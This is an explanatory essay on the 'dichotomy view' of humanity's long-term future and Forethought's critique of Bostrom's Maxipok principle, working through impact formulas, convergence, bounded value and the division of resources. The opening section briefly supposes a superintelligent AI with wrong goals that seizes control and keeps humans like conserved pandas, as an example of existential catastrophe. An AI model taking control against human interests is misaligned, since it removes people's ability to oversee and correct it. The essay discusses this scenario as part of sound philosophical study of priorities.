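# The dichotomy view of the future's value and Forethought's critique

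## What is the dichotomy view, and why would it make preventing existential catastrophe the priority?

The dichotomy view holds that humanity's possible long-term futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other nearly as good as possible, with very little between them. People who care about the very long run have used the view to defend Maxipok, the rule that altruists should above all try to prevent existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, named the view "Dichotomy" and argued against it.

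An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A totalitarian regime that took over the world and never fell would count, even if billions of people went on living under it. MacAskill and Assadi also give the example of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

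Dichotomy is a claim about how value is spread over the possible futures, while Maxipok is advice about what to do. Someone could accept Dichotomy and still doubt Maxipok, for instance because nobody knows how to lower the risk of existential catastrophe, or could follow Maxipok for reasons unrelated to Dichotomy. Most of the argument is about whether Dichotomy, if true, would be enough to support Maxipok.

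### Bostrom's case for putting safety first

The advice grew out of Nick Bostrom's (2003) estimate, in *Astronomical Waste*, of how many potential lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that a very advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ or fewer. On those figures, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives. Even with no simulated minds and only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

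Although delaying space settlement loses value, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. A short delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future's value, while a catastrophe loses all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. We can reconstruct the estimate by assuming that the usable future lasts at least a billion years and yields value at a steady rate, so one per cent of it is at least ten million years' worth. He concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

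Bostrom compares safety with speed. His only assumption about the quality of life in a settled universe was that the lives would be worth living, which he rightly called a weak assumption. It is enough to show that losing the future would be terrible, but it leaves open whether one surviving civilisation might be worth ten times as much as another. If that is possible, quality is worth working on alongside speed and safety.

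In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom condensed the conclusion into Maxipok, the principle of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and some readers think its critics forget this.

Maxipok is often paired, and easily confused, with strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) base their argument largely on the potential size of that future. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans will one day fill the Milky Way adds some 10³² lives to the expected total. Their benchmark for near-term spending is antimalarial bednets, which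 save a life for about $4,000. But an argument from size supports anything that makes a huge future better. Greaves and MacAskill discuss influencing which lasting state a surviving civilisation ends up in, as well as helping civilisation survive. Moving from strong longtermism to Maxipok therefore requires a further reason to think that survival is the only thing about the far future worth trying to change.

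### The exchange between Beckstead and Bostrom

In May 2013, Nick Beckstead laid out Bostrom's reasoning as a series of steps. Humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation, and so is the expected value of the future. This means that what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential. Some available actions reduce existential risk by a non-negligible amount. Therefore, which action is best depends mainly on how the actions affect existential risk.

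Beckstead objected to the last step. Bostrom had shown that safety outweighs faster development and ordinary near-term benefits, but he had not compared it with what Beckstead called trajectory changes, meaning lasting alterations in the course that the world's development takes. Beckstead's model was path dependence, the familiar phenomenon in which an arrangement persists because switching has become too costly. The QWERTY keyboard is the stock example. Values, social norms and political systems might stick in the same way for very much longer, and some might stick in a form worse than the alternatives without ruining everything. Of course extinction would be worse than a set of norms that made the whole future a millionth less good. That alone does not settle where effort should go, since one also has to know how much effort each problem already gets and how far it would yield to more.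 So Beckstead proposed a broader principle: make the path-dependent aspects of the far future go as well as possible. (In his usage, preventing an existential catastrophe is itself an extreme trajectory change. The narrower usage followed here keeps the term for lasting changes that work in some other way.)

Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his essay. Bostrom first objected to the method, writing that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best", which is safe but useless. He then pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because being permanently trapped in a radically suboptimal state is one.

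Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely scenarios divide into a very good group and a very bad one. If many roughly equally plausible scenarios instead range gradually from bad to good, the concept is less useful and one needs "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is "quite dichotomous", and many sufficiently good civilisations might over time "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would get ever closer to the best course wherever they started.

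These reasons differ greatly in strength. Because extinction is all or nothing, one cluster exists and has a clear boundary. But this does not show how widely the surviving civilisations differ from one another, which is what Beckstead was asking about. The case for the dichotomy therefore depends entirely on the idea that good civilisations converge, which Bostrom reported as "a thought" and did not argue for.

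Bostrom partly retracted this view in the same reply. He allowed that some parameters, including global values and coordination, might vary more or less continuously in a certain class of scenarios, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. So in 2013 he defended a conditional claim, that Maxipok is a good tool to the extent that the futures divide sharply. The unconditional version came later, from critics asking what would have to be true for an exclusive focus on existential risk to be right.

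### Dichotomy and the impact formula

MacAskill and Assadi supplied both the categorical version and the label. Forethought's earlier series, *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), begins with different terms. In its second essay, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether "easy eutopia" is true, meaning that near-best futures (those with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one) cover such a wide range of possibilities that a surviving society would probably reach one without aiming carefully for it. Easy eutopia could lead to a dichotomous distribution, but it is a separate claim.

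The 2026 definition concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It excludes value that would exist anyway, for example on some distant inhabited planet. Dichotomy is the claim that this difference has a "very strongly bimodal" distribution, and that it keeps this shape whatever anyone does. A bimodal distribution has two peaks, here with a substantial share of the probability at or near zero, another substantial share at some high value, and little in between.

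The demanding part of the definition is its last clause, which says that no action can move the outcome out of the two clusters. A forecast could have two distinct peaks even if people were able to create a middling future on purpose, so the peaks alone wouldn't show what people can achieve. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons someone might believe Dichotomy's stronger claim: surviving societies converge on a near-best form, moral value has a low ceiling, and the best uses of resources are far more valuable than nearly all others.

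To connect the distribution of value with the choice of actions they need a way to say where an action's benefit comes from. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money at stake. For each there are two quantities. P is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K is the expected value of the future given that none occurs. These correspond closely to the factors that MacAskill calls Surviving and Flourishing. If a catastrophe counts as zero, expected value is P times K, and the gain from choosing x over the baseline is

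ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's existential impact, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the baseline value of a surviving future. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its trajectory impact, which is the change in the value of a surviving future multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action. If an action changes both P and K, trajectory impact includes the interaction between the two changes. This is a convention, and it makes little difference when the changes are small.

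Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is a substantive assumption. A permanent tyranny full of misery would be worse than an empty universe, and making it less cruel would do good without changing either P or K. If catastrophes have an average value C, which actions can also affect, then Kb in the existential term becomes Kb − Cb and the formula gains a third term, (1 − Px)(Cx − Cb). Under maxipok, this third term doesn't count, because only the probability of catastrophe matters.

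### Strong World Government

In a thought experiment from the same paper, the two kinds of impact conflict. Small terrorist groups can now kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

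Suppose a surviving future without the world government is worth 1 and there are no other risks. Then Pb = 0.99, Kb = 1, Px = 1 and Kx = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the government makes things worse in expectation, but anyone following Maxipok would form it.

The extra safety would be worthwhile if the world government reduced the value of the future by less than 1%. In general, a safety measure is worthwhile as long as the fraction of value it sacrifices is below (Px − Pb)/Px. A measure that cut existential risk from 20% to 10% would justify giving up as much as 11% of the future's value. When the starting risk is small, a small loss of value is enough to cancel the benefit of removing it.

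The example shows only that Maxipok could go wrong, because MacAskill and Assadi stipulate the 5% loss. A defender of Dichotomy could interpret that figure as an average: under the world government, there is a 95% chance of a future as good as any other and a 5% chance that authoritarian control eventually destroys nearly everything of value. The government then replaces a 1% existential risk with a 5% one. The total is still −0.04, but all of it is now existential impact, so Maxipok gives the right answer. For its defenders, Dichotomy's main advantage is that, if it is true, apparent losses of quality are really risks of catastrophe, and a rule that tracks only catastrophe misses nothing important.

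### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

A rule of thumb cannot follow from a claim about probabilities, so MacAskill and Assadi also restate Maxipok as a claim that can be true or false: in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is close to near-best on existential impact. As an illustration, they suggest 90% of the maximum possible impact for "near-best" and 88% for "close to near-best". The claim is similar in form to Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism, in which every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.

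This precise version is weaker than the original advice in one respect. A decision-maker can use it to discard every option with a poor existential impact without losing any near-best option, but it does not guarantee that the option with the highest existential impact is a good one. Suppose one policy scores 1.0 on existential impact and −0.5 on trajectory impact, and a rival scores 0.9 and 0. The rival is best overall, and its existential impact is 90% of the maximum, so the precise claim holds. Someone who maximised the chance of an OK outcome would choose the first policy and lose nearly half the available value.

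Dichotomy alone does not entail even this weaker claim, so MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that any gain from moving outcomes within a cluster is very small compared with the difference in value between the clusters. They call these assumptions fairly innocuous and grant them for the sake of argument. The second deserves closer scrutiny, and the check that follows is independent of their paper.

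Real actions change the probability of survival only slightly, so their expected value is a small fraction of the gap in value between the clusters. An improvement within the good cluster can be worth more than that fraction, even if it is tiny compared with the whole gap.

Suppose the good cluster runs from 0.90 to 1.00, catastrophe is worth zero, and the chance of survival is 80%. If the surviving future is worth 0.90, a project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point has an impact of 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. A project that raises the value of the surviving future from 0.90 to 0.95, without changing the risk, has an impact of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040. That is more than four times as much, although the improvement covers only about an eighteenth of the distance between the clusters. The second project has the larger impact unless the chance of survival is below 18%.

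A cluster that wide is a fair reading of the view. MacAskill and Assadi interpret Bostrom's remark about the optimal track to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will go on to achieve, say, 90%, and they add that Dichotomy would then hold. On that reading, futures at 0.90 and 1.00 both belong to the good cluster. If the 5% in Strong World Government is a certain loss, from 1.00 to 0.95, that future belongs there too, so the example is compatible with Dichotomy and still a counterexample to Maxipok.

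The inference therefore holds only if attainable differences within a cluster are small compared with the attainable change in the probability of survival. How small depends on how strictly one reads "near-best". Let M be the largest available existential impact, and let trajectory impacts run from −t to +t. If the safest option has the worst trajectory impact and a rival has the best, the rival can be near-best overall with an existential impact as low as 0.9M − 1.9t. That stays above 0.88M only if t is no more than about 1% of M. If people can add at most one percentage point to the chance of survival, M is about 0.01, and the differences they can make among surviving futures must be no larger than roughly one part in ten thousand. Replacing 88% with a very forgiving 50% relaxes this limit to about two parts in a thousand, which is still far narrower than a cluster ten points wide.

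The requirement is easier to meet when a decision can raise the chance of survival by more. A decision that could raise it by twenty percentage points would outweigh the move from 0.90 to 0.95 several times over. So the step from Dichotomy to Maxipok is safest where existential risk is both high and easy to reduce, and weakest where the remaining risk is small or hard to reduce.

This doesn't weaken MacAskill and Assadi's case, because they conceded the assumption to their opponents, but it makes Maxipok harder to defend. Its defenders could argue that surviving civilisations end up almost exactly as good as one another, which is a much stronger claim than that they all end up near the top. Or they could grant that futures in the good cluster vary somewhat in value, and argue that nobody today can predictably influence where in the cluster the future ends up. The second defence might well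 succeed, but it is an argument about what people can influence, and it would keep most of its force even if futures were not dichotomous.

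## Why might surviving civilisations end up either near-worthless or near-best?

Dichotomy looks false at first sight. If one person came to rule the world through a regime that never fell, the society that followed could be as good or as bad as the ruler wanted, or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi raise this case before they turn to the view's defence. A defender has to explain why surviving civilisations wouldn't end up in the middle of that range. Possible explanations are convergence, a low ceiling on value, or the great superiority of the best uses of resources. These partly conflict, because a low ceiling makes a great future easy to reach, but a great future is easy to miss if only a few uses of resources are far better than the rest.

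### Convergence on the best society

The convergence argument is that societies past some ethical threshold improve until they are close to optimal, while those below it decay until they are worth almost nothing. In an extreme version, nearly every society that avoids extinction ends up in a single form, either because people work out what is right and act on it, or because cultural evolution eliminates the alternatives. That form need not be ideal. If every surviving society were bound to end up equally mediocre, the only thing left to influence would still be whether any survived.

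Superintelligent AI could create the threshold. Suppose its builders instruct it to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer (an approach called coherent extrapolated volition), rather than giving it a list of values. Slightly kinder or wiser builders would then make little difference, because the AI would do the moral thinking, and many different projects would lead to about equally good outcomes. An AI that powerful could also undo bad institutions from before its time. But if the builders got the instruction wrong, a superintelligence acting on the mistake might destroy nearly everything of value. Civilisations would therefore fall into one of the two clusters depending on whether the builders got the instruction right. This is the most concrete mechanism proposed, but it assumes that one AI takes control and that people's considered wishes roughly agree.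 If power stays spread over many states, companies and AI systems, no single project's success or failure would decide the outcome.

Wealth might also lead societies to converge on devoting most of their resources to moral aims. Suppose people have what economists call quasilinear preferences, U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what a person spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra dollar of x adds less utility than the one before, while each extra dollar of y adds about as much as the last. Consider someone whose utility is ln x + y/1,000,000, with spending in dollars. She spends her first million on herself, because until then another dollar spent that way adds more utility than a dollar spent on moral aims. Every dollar after that goes to moral aims, so with a billion dollars she devotes 99.9% of her money to them, even though her moral concern is very weak. If future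 people are millions of times richer than we are, only those with no moral concern at all would still spend mostly on themselves.

This shows that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever desires fade most slowly as they are met. Those desires may be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Rivalry can have the same effect. A person who wants to be the richest alive stops wanting more once she is, but if many people want it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. If the slow-fading desire is moral, it may still be mistaken, and the resources might go into building endless temples to a favourite god.

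Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) roughly checks this argument against how much billionaires give today. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The imaginary billionaire above would give nearly everything. These figures show no sign that real billionaires are making the switch, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, because they may have even weaker moral preferences and switch only at a far greater level of wealth.

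The immortal dictator is a harder case for the convergence view. Competition cannot force such a ruler to change, so convergence would have to come from moral insight. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected that, under good conditions, even a dictator would work out what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, the dictator could avoid learning what is good in order to protect their existing preferences.

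For society as a whole, the convergence would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating. Most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Almost everyone already values health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought argues that this doesn't show humanity is close to converging, since people value these things largely because they help with nearly any goal. Once technology allows a life built for maximum pleasure and a different life built for maximum satisfaction of preferences, supporters of the two ideals will want different things. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up far apart after more of it.

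Past moral progress is not a much better guide. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Even where the progress is real, much of it happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens cannot protest, and neither could digital minds designed to be unable to complain. Superintelligent advisers would correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which surely cause a good deal of today's disagreement. But people choose what to ask their advisers. Politicians today mostly appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong.

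Forethought's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien, and they might accept it without acting on it or avoid finding out about it. If there are no such facts, and what is right for each person depends on what that person would want after reflection, there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same view. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and how to reflect, for instance how far to trust intuitions over simple principles.

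One reply is that people who want the good *de dicto* have a reason to converge even if nobody knows the moral truth, because they can treat one another's opinions as evidence about what is best. According to agreement theorems, rational agents who start from the same prior probabilities and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. As these people pooled their information, their confidence in the various moral theories would converge, and so would the futures they tried to build. This wouldn't work for people with fixed attachments, since someone devoted to forests and someone devoted to cathedrals could share all their information and still want different things.

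The rejoinder works for the people it describes, if they share a starting point. That is a large assumption in ethics, because their priors would differ on questions like how far to trust intuitions. There may also be few such people, since Forethought suspects that most people today would find deferring to their idealised selves confusing or unattractive. Even if people did agree, they might settle on something mediocre. That would be enough for Dichotomy, but not for the hopeful version in which survivors reach the top.

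So the case for a general tendency towards the best society is weak. The dilemma is less damaging to the claim that other societies end up near-worthless. If small differences in moral outlook lead to the loss of nearly all the available value, as Forethought suggests in the dilemma's second horn, then societies that fail to converge may be close to worthless, which is half of what a defender of Dichotomy believes.

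### A ceiling on value

Convergence would be unnecessary if near-best futures were easy to reach anyway. They might be if moral value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses bounded total utilitarianism as the example. Add up the wellbeing of everyone in an outcome o, with zero for anyone who does not exist in it, and put the total through a function f that always rises but never passes a maximum, such as the hyperbolic tangent:

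V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)).

More wellbeing always makes the future better, but it hardly matters once the total is already large. If the maximum value of the future is low enough, humanity either dies out early or gets close to that maximum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Common-sense utopia" makes such a ceiling attractive. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi report that their common-sense intuitions favour a guarantee of this future over a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good that better future is.

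Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines quantities of value through gambles of this kind. One great future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the other. By that measure, refusing the 0.1% gamble implies only that Common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best future. To count it as near-best, we would also have to prefer a guarantee of it to a 90% chance of the best future with a 10% risk of extinction. Many of us might, but reluctance to gamble with the lives of everyone now alive could explain that preference just as well as an upper limit on value could.

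A ceiling is also attractive because it prevents fanaticism, the readiness to make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. In the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite, an unbounded theory implies that you should pay any finite price to play. If the value of prizes is capped, any given sacrifice is unjustified when the chance of winning is small enough.

But the ceiling has to lie within a narrow range. If it is too high, most surviving societies end up far below it, and if it is too low, the world is already near it and protecting the long-term future would add little.

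The size of the universe makes this harder. The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. If everything humanity could ever add amounts to a billionth of the scale on which a hyperbolic tangent bends, the slope changes by at most about two parts in a billion, so twice as much wellbeing adds almost exactly twice as much value. The ceiling then has no practical effect on choices among good futures, and Common-sense utopia, with one star system out of some 10²² within reach, again looks tiny. Judgements about what to do today would also depend on how well distant aliens and ancient societies fared, which seems absurd.

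A defender can instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, which is a natural move because Dichotomy is already defined in terms of that difference. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, oddly, such a view can rank one option above another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

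The result also depends on how the view combines good and bad things. It might subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling, or it might limit each separately and then add the two. Suppose one star system's worth of good achieves half the maximum, as with the function v(n) = n/(1 + n), where n is the number of star systems, and the view treats bad things symmetrically. Suppose also that a civilisation fills all 10²² accessible systems, with one system's worth of suffering and the rest flourishing. If the view subtracts first, this future is worth almost exactly the maximum. If it limits each separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so the total is just under half the maximum. If one good system instead achieved 90% of the maximum, one bad system would leave only about 10%.

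MacAskill and Moorhouse rightly conclude that separate counting makes a near-best future very hard to reach, but this does not refute Dichotomy. On the formula just given, a full-sized civilisation lands between 10% and 90% of the maximum only if the bad share is between roughly one part in 10²³ and one part in 10²¹. A smaller share puts it near the maximum and a larger one puts it near zero, so the futures would form two sharp clusters. However, almost any surviving society, including ones that most people would love to live in, would fall in the cluster near zero. Preventing existential catastrophe would then mean eliminating nearly every trace of suffering, which is far from what the phrase usually suggests.

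This result requires a limit to how bad a future can be, and there probably isn't one. In MacAskill and Assadi's "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings in long lives of excruciating pain. A decision-maker can leave things as they are or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. Having ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad, even though having ten times as many happy people may not seem ten times as good. If so, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the painless ending is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a probability below 0.1, which fits the chance of the larger hell.) However bad the first hell is, a large enough expansion could always make it twice as bad, so badness would have no limit.

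If value has an upper bound but no lower bound, bad futures vary immensely in value, and the best available action might be to make some of them less terrible. Maxipok also faces a worse problem. If a utopia around one star is already close to the maximum, filling all 10²² accessible systems with happy people adds almost nothing, but filling them with hells multiplies the harm by 10²². Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that outcome were more than about one in 10²², and extinction would look desirable unless aliens who would otherwise settle the same region were even more likely to create hells.

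Vast numbers of miserable lives may be unlikely among free people, because those who would rather die could end their lives. But this doesn't apply to minds whose owners have taken away that option, or to victims someone creates in order to threaten others. And at odds of one in 10²², the argument would have to be almost certainly right to help.

Joint counting still allows a version in which near-best futures are easy to reach. But in that version too, a small change can make a large difference to a future's value. If millions of galaxies of good exactly offset a million galaxies of bad, together they are worth nothing, yet adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole a great future, which is hard to believe. The bounded defence of Dichotomy therefore depends on a low ceiling that applies only to humanity's own contribution, with good and bad counted jointly.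 I would not rule out that combination, but few people would arrive at it unless they were looking for a way to defend Dichotomy.

### Extremity of the Best

The remaining argument, which doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling, is that the best use of resources may be orders of magnitude better than nearly all the alternatives. Let "valorium" stand for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computing material that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. If the gap is that large, a future society that does something else with its resources will create almost no value compared with one that devotes itself to producing valorium.

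MacAskill and Assadi define Extremity of the Best by comparing two groups of likely future uses of resources, assuming no early extinction. They rank the uses by efficiency, meaning value per unit of resources. The ordinary group contains the uses with positive value, except any that reach 90% of the efficiency found at the 99.9th percentile. The top group contains only uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best. Extremity of the Best is true if the ordinary group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the top group's. Fewer than one in a hundred of the ordinary uses could then be even a tenth as efficient as the best.

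The dichotomy depends on how the best uses of resources compare with the ones people are likely to choose. Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, it doesn't follow that almost every future use of resources will be. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. A heavy-tailed distribution of value, in which extreme values are fairly common, would not be enough either, since the ratio between the best uses and the likely ones depends on how heavy the tail is and where physical limits cut it off.

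The direct evidence comes from human experience, so it is mainly relevant to theories that value pleasure. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse sensibly suspect that both men were exaggerating.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tried to measure such differences in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). In 2019 they paid people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to describe their most intense pleasures and pains, rate them from 0 to 10, and estimate how many times more intense the most intense was than the second most intense. They analysed 97 of the 110 responses, having discarded the rest as likely bots or unserious answers. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Six or seven such doublings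 would make the most intense experiences about a hundred times as intense as the mildest.

The survey cannot show that the steps lower down are equally large, and its numbers depend heavily on the wording. On the 0-to-10 scale, respondents gave their greatest pleasure an average of 9.3 and their second greatest 8.4, a ratio of only about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy plausibly suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences together at the top of such scales, but people may also exaggerate when asked how many times more intense one experience was than another. About a dozen respondents rated their second most intense experience above their first. Even a hundredfold range from the mildest experience to the strongest would be smaller than a thousandfold gap between the best uses and the average of the rest.

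Psychophysics offers some opposing evidence. Under Weber–Fechner laws, a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so doubling the light in a room makes it look much less than twice as bright. There are signs that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. This would limit differences in value within one kind of experience, but not between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

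MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers whether they would prefer a guarantee of ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives or a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. In a version without risk, the alternative to the guarantee is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the guarantee implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. Most people would probably take the guarantee, though perhaps only because they can't imagine the alternative.

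However, these choices compare valorium with a human being's finest hours, while the thousandfold test compares it with the average ordinary use of resources, which could be much less efficient. If ordinary use were fifty times less efficient, valorium would need to be only twenty times better than those hours to pass. Human limits may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can hardly ever gain as much in that time, so selection favoured intense pain more than intense joy. Engineers designing minds would not face that constraint.

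Other theories of wellbeing make the question even harder. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, the answer depends on how to compare the strength of desires between very different beings. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

In the 2025 essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely that the best uses of resources are far better than most others. In 2026, MacAskill and Assadi recommended agnosticism about Extremity of the Best. The positions are compatible because the earlier one required a much smaller gap between the best uses and the rest. If typical uses were a twentieth as good as the best, most futures would fall far short of their potential, but the thousandfold test would not be met. Agnosticism seems right on this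 evidence, and it makes Extremity of the Best the most serious argument for Dichotomy. But Extremity of the Best describes individual uses of resources, and a civilisation could devote half its galaxies to valorium and the other half to something else.

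## Would divided resources, uncertainty and lock-in produce futures in between?

A civilisation that devoted half its galaxies to valorium would be worth about half as much as one that devoted all of them, so it would fall in the gap between Dichotomy's two clusters. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such divided futures are likely enough to undermine Dichotomy, and that uncertainty about ethics fills the gap further. Some people defend Maxipok without relying on Dichotomy, arguing that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects.

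### Dividing up space

Suppose groups with different values settle space, each taking territory roughly in proportion to its power at the time. If a share s of all resources goes to people who make valorium, and everyone else's use is a thousandth as efficient, the future has s + (1 − s)/1,000 of the maximum value, which is about 10% for a 10% share and 60% for a 60% share. So even if Extremity of the Best is true, the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to the maximum. Convergence doesn't rule out futures in between either, as long as some groups stay outside the range from which societies improve. Even a single person might split a budget between selfish aims, good moral aims and mistaken ones.

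People alive before resources are divided could change the shares. Raising the share of the groups with the best values from 10% to 11% would add about 1% of the maximum possible value without preventing a catastrophe.

The likelihood of such a split depends on who holds power. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that rapid progress in AI would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, even if no small group took over. That would make a split among rival states less likely, though citizens of the dominant country or alliance could still want different things and divide its territory among themselves.

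The argument also looks weaker if there are very many groups. With thousands of territories, some would do well and others badly, but the differences would average out, so all surviving futures would have nearly the same total value. The priority would then be to avoid extinction until the division had happened.

Suppose a surviving future's resources are divided equally among n territories. Each has an independent 10% chance of putting its resources to the best use, and otherwise produces nothing of value. If the maximum value is 1, the average is 0.1 for any n, and the standard deviation is √(0.09/n). With two territories, the standard deviation is 0.21, and there is an 18% chance that exactly one succeeds and the future is worth half the maximum. With 10,000 territories, the standard deviation is 0.003, so about 95% of surviving futures are worth between 0.094 and 0.106. Including extinction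 at zero, futures then form two sharp clusters, with the upper one at only a tenth of the maximum.

But the upper cluster stays where it is only if nobody can change the 10%. Raising it to 11% would move the cluster up by 0.01, more than three standard deviations, and Dichotomy implies that no action can do this. Once space has been divided, someone who influences a single territory can change the total by at most one part in 10,000. An earlier choice about how to allocate space, or about which AI advisers the settlers take with them, could affect every territory at once.

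Such shared causes also prevent the differences from averaging out. If the outcomes in any two territories have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.3√ρ, however many territories there are. At a correlation of 0.5, that minimum is 0.21, the same as the standard deviation for two independent territories. At a correlation of 1, all the territories succeed or fail together, so the outcome is again all or nothing. Middling futures are therefore a serious possibility when there are few groups or when many groups are partly alike, and the objection works only if the groups are both numerous and nearly independent.

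### Trade and threats

Groups that can bargain may get much more out of the same resources. Forethought imagines a majority who would be content with Common-sense utopia and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other galaxy, both get almost everything they want. The Milky Way has perhaps one in a hundred billion of the reachable stars, so the utilitarians give up almost nothing by leaving it to the majority. Groups might also trade because they care about different places or differ in patience or attitude to risk. Superintelligent AI could make contracts binding and negotiation easy, which would remove much of what prevents such deals today.

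Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings who have both. Such agreements are less likely when each side wants as much as possible of one very specific thing. For example, worshippers of two rival gods can offer each other less than either can offer an environmentalist.

If trade can satisfy everyone whose wants are limited using few resources, the rest of the universe goes to people whose wants are unlimited. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among these people as in the whole population. If power is evenly spread, altruists would then end up with about 1% of the resources if one person in a thousand is an altruist, and about half if one in twenty is. Only some of these altruists would have the right values, so trade could greatly increase the future's value and still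 leave it far below the maximum.

People with weak moral preferences could also improve the future by acting together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of a thousand people gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending their money on themselves, and 0.01 units from each person who spends their money on the shared cause instead. Nobody gains by contributing alone, but if everyone contributes, each gets 10 units. People with the same values could therefore produce a selfish future or a much better one, depending on whether they can make a binding agreement.

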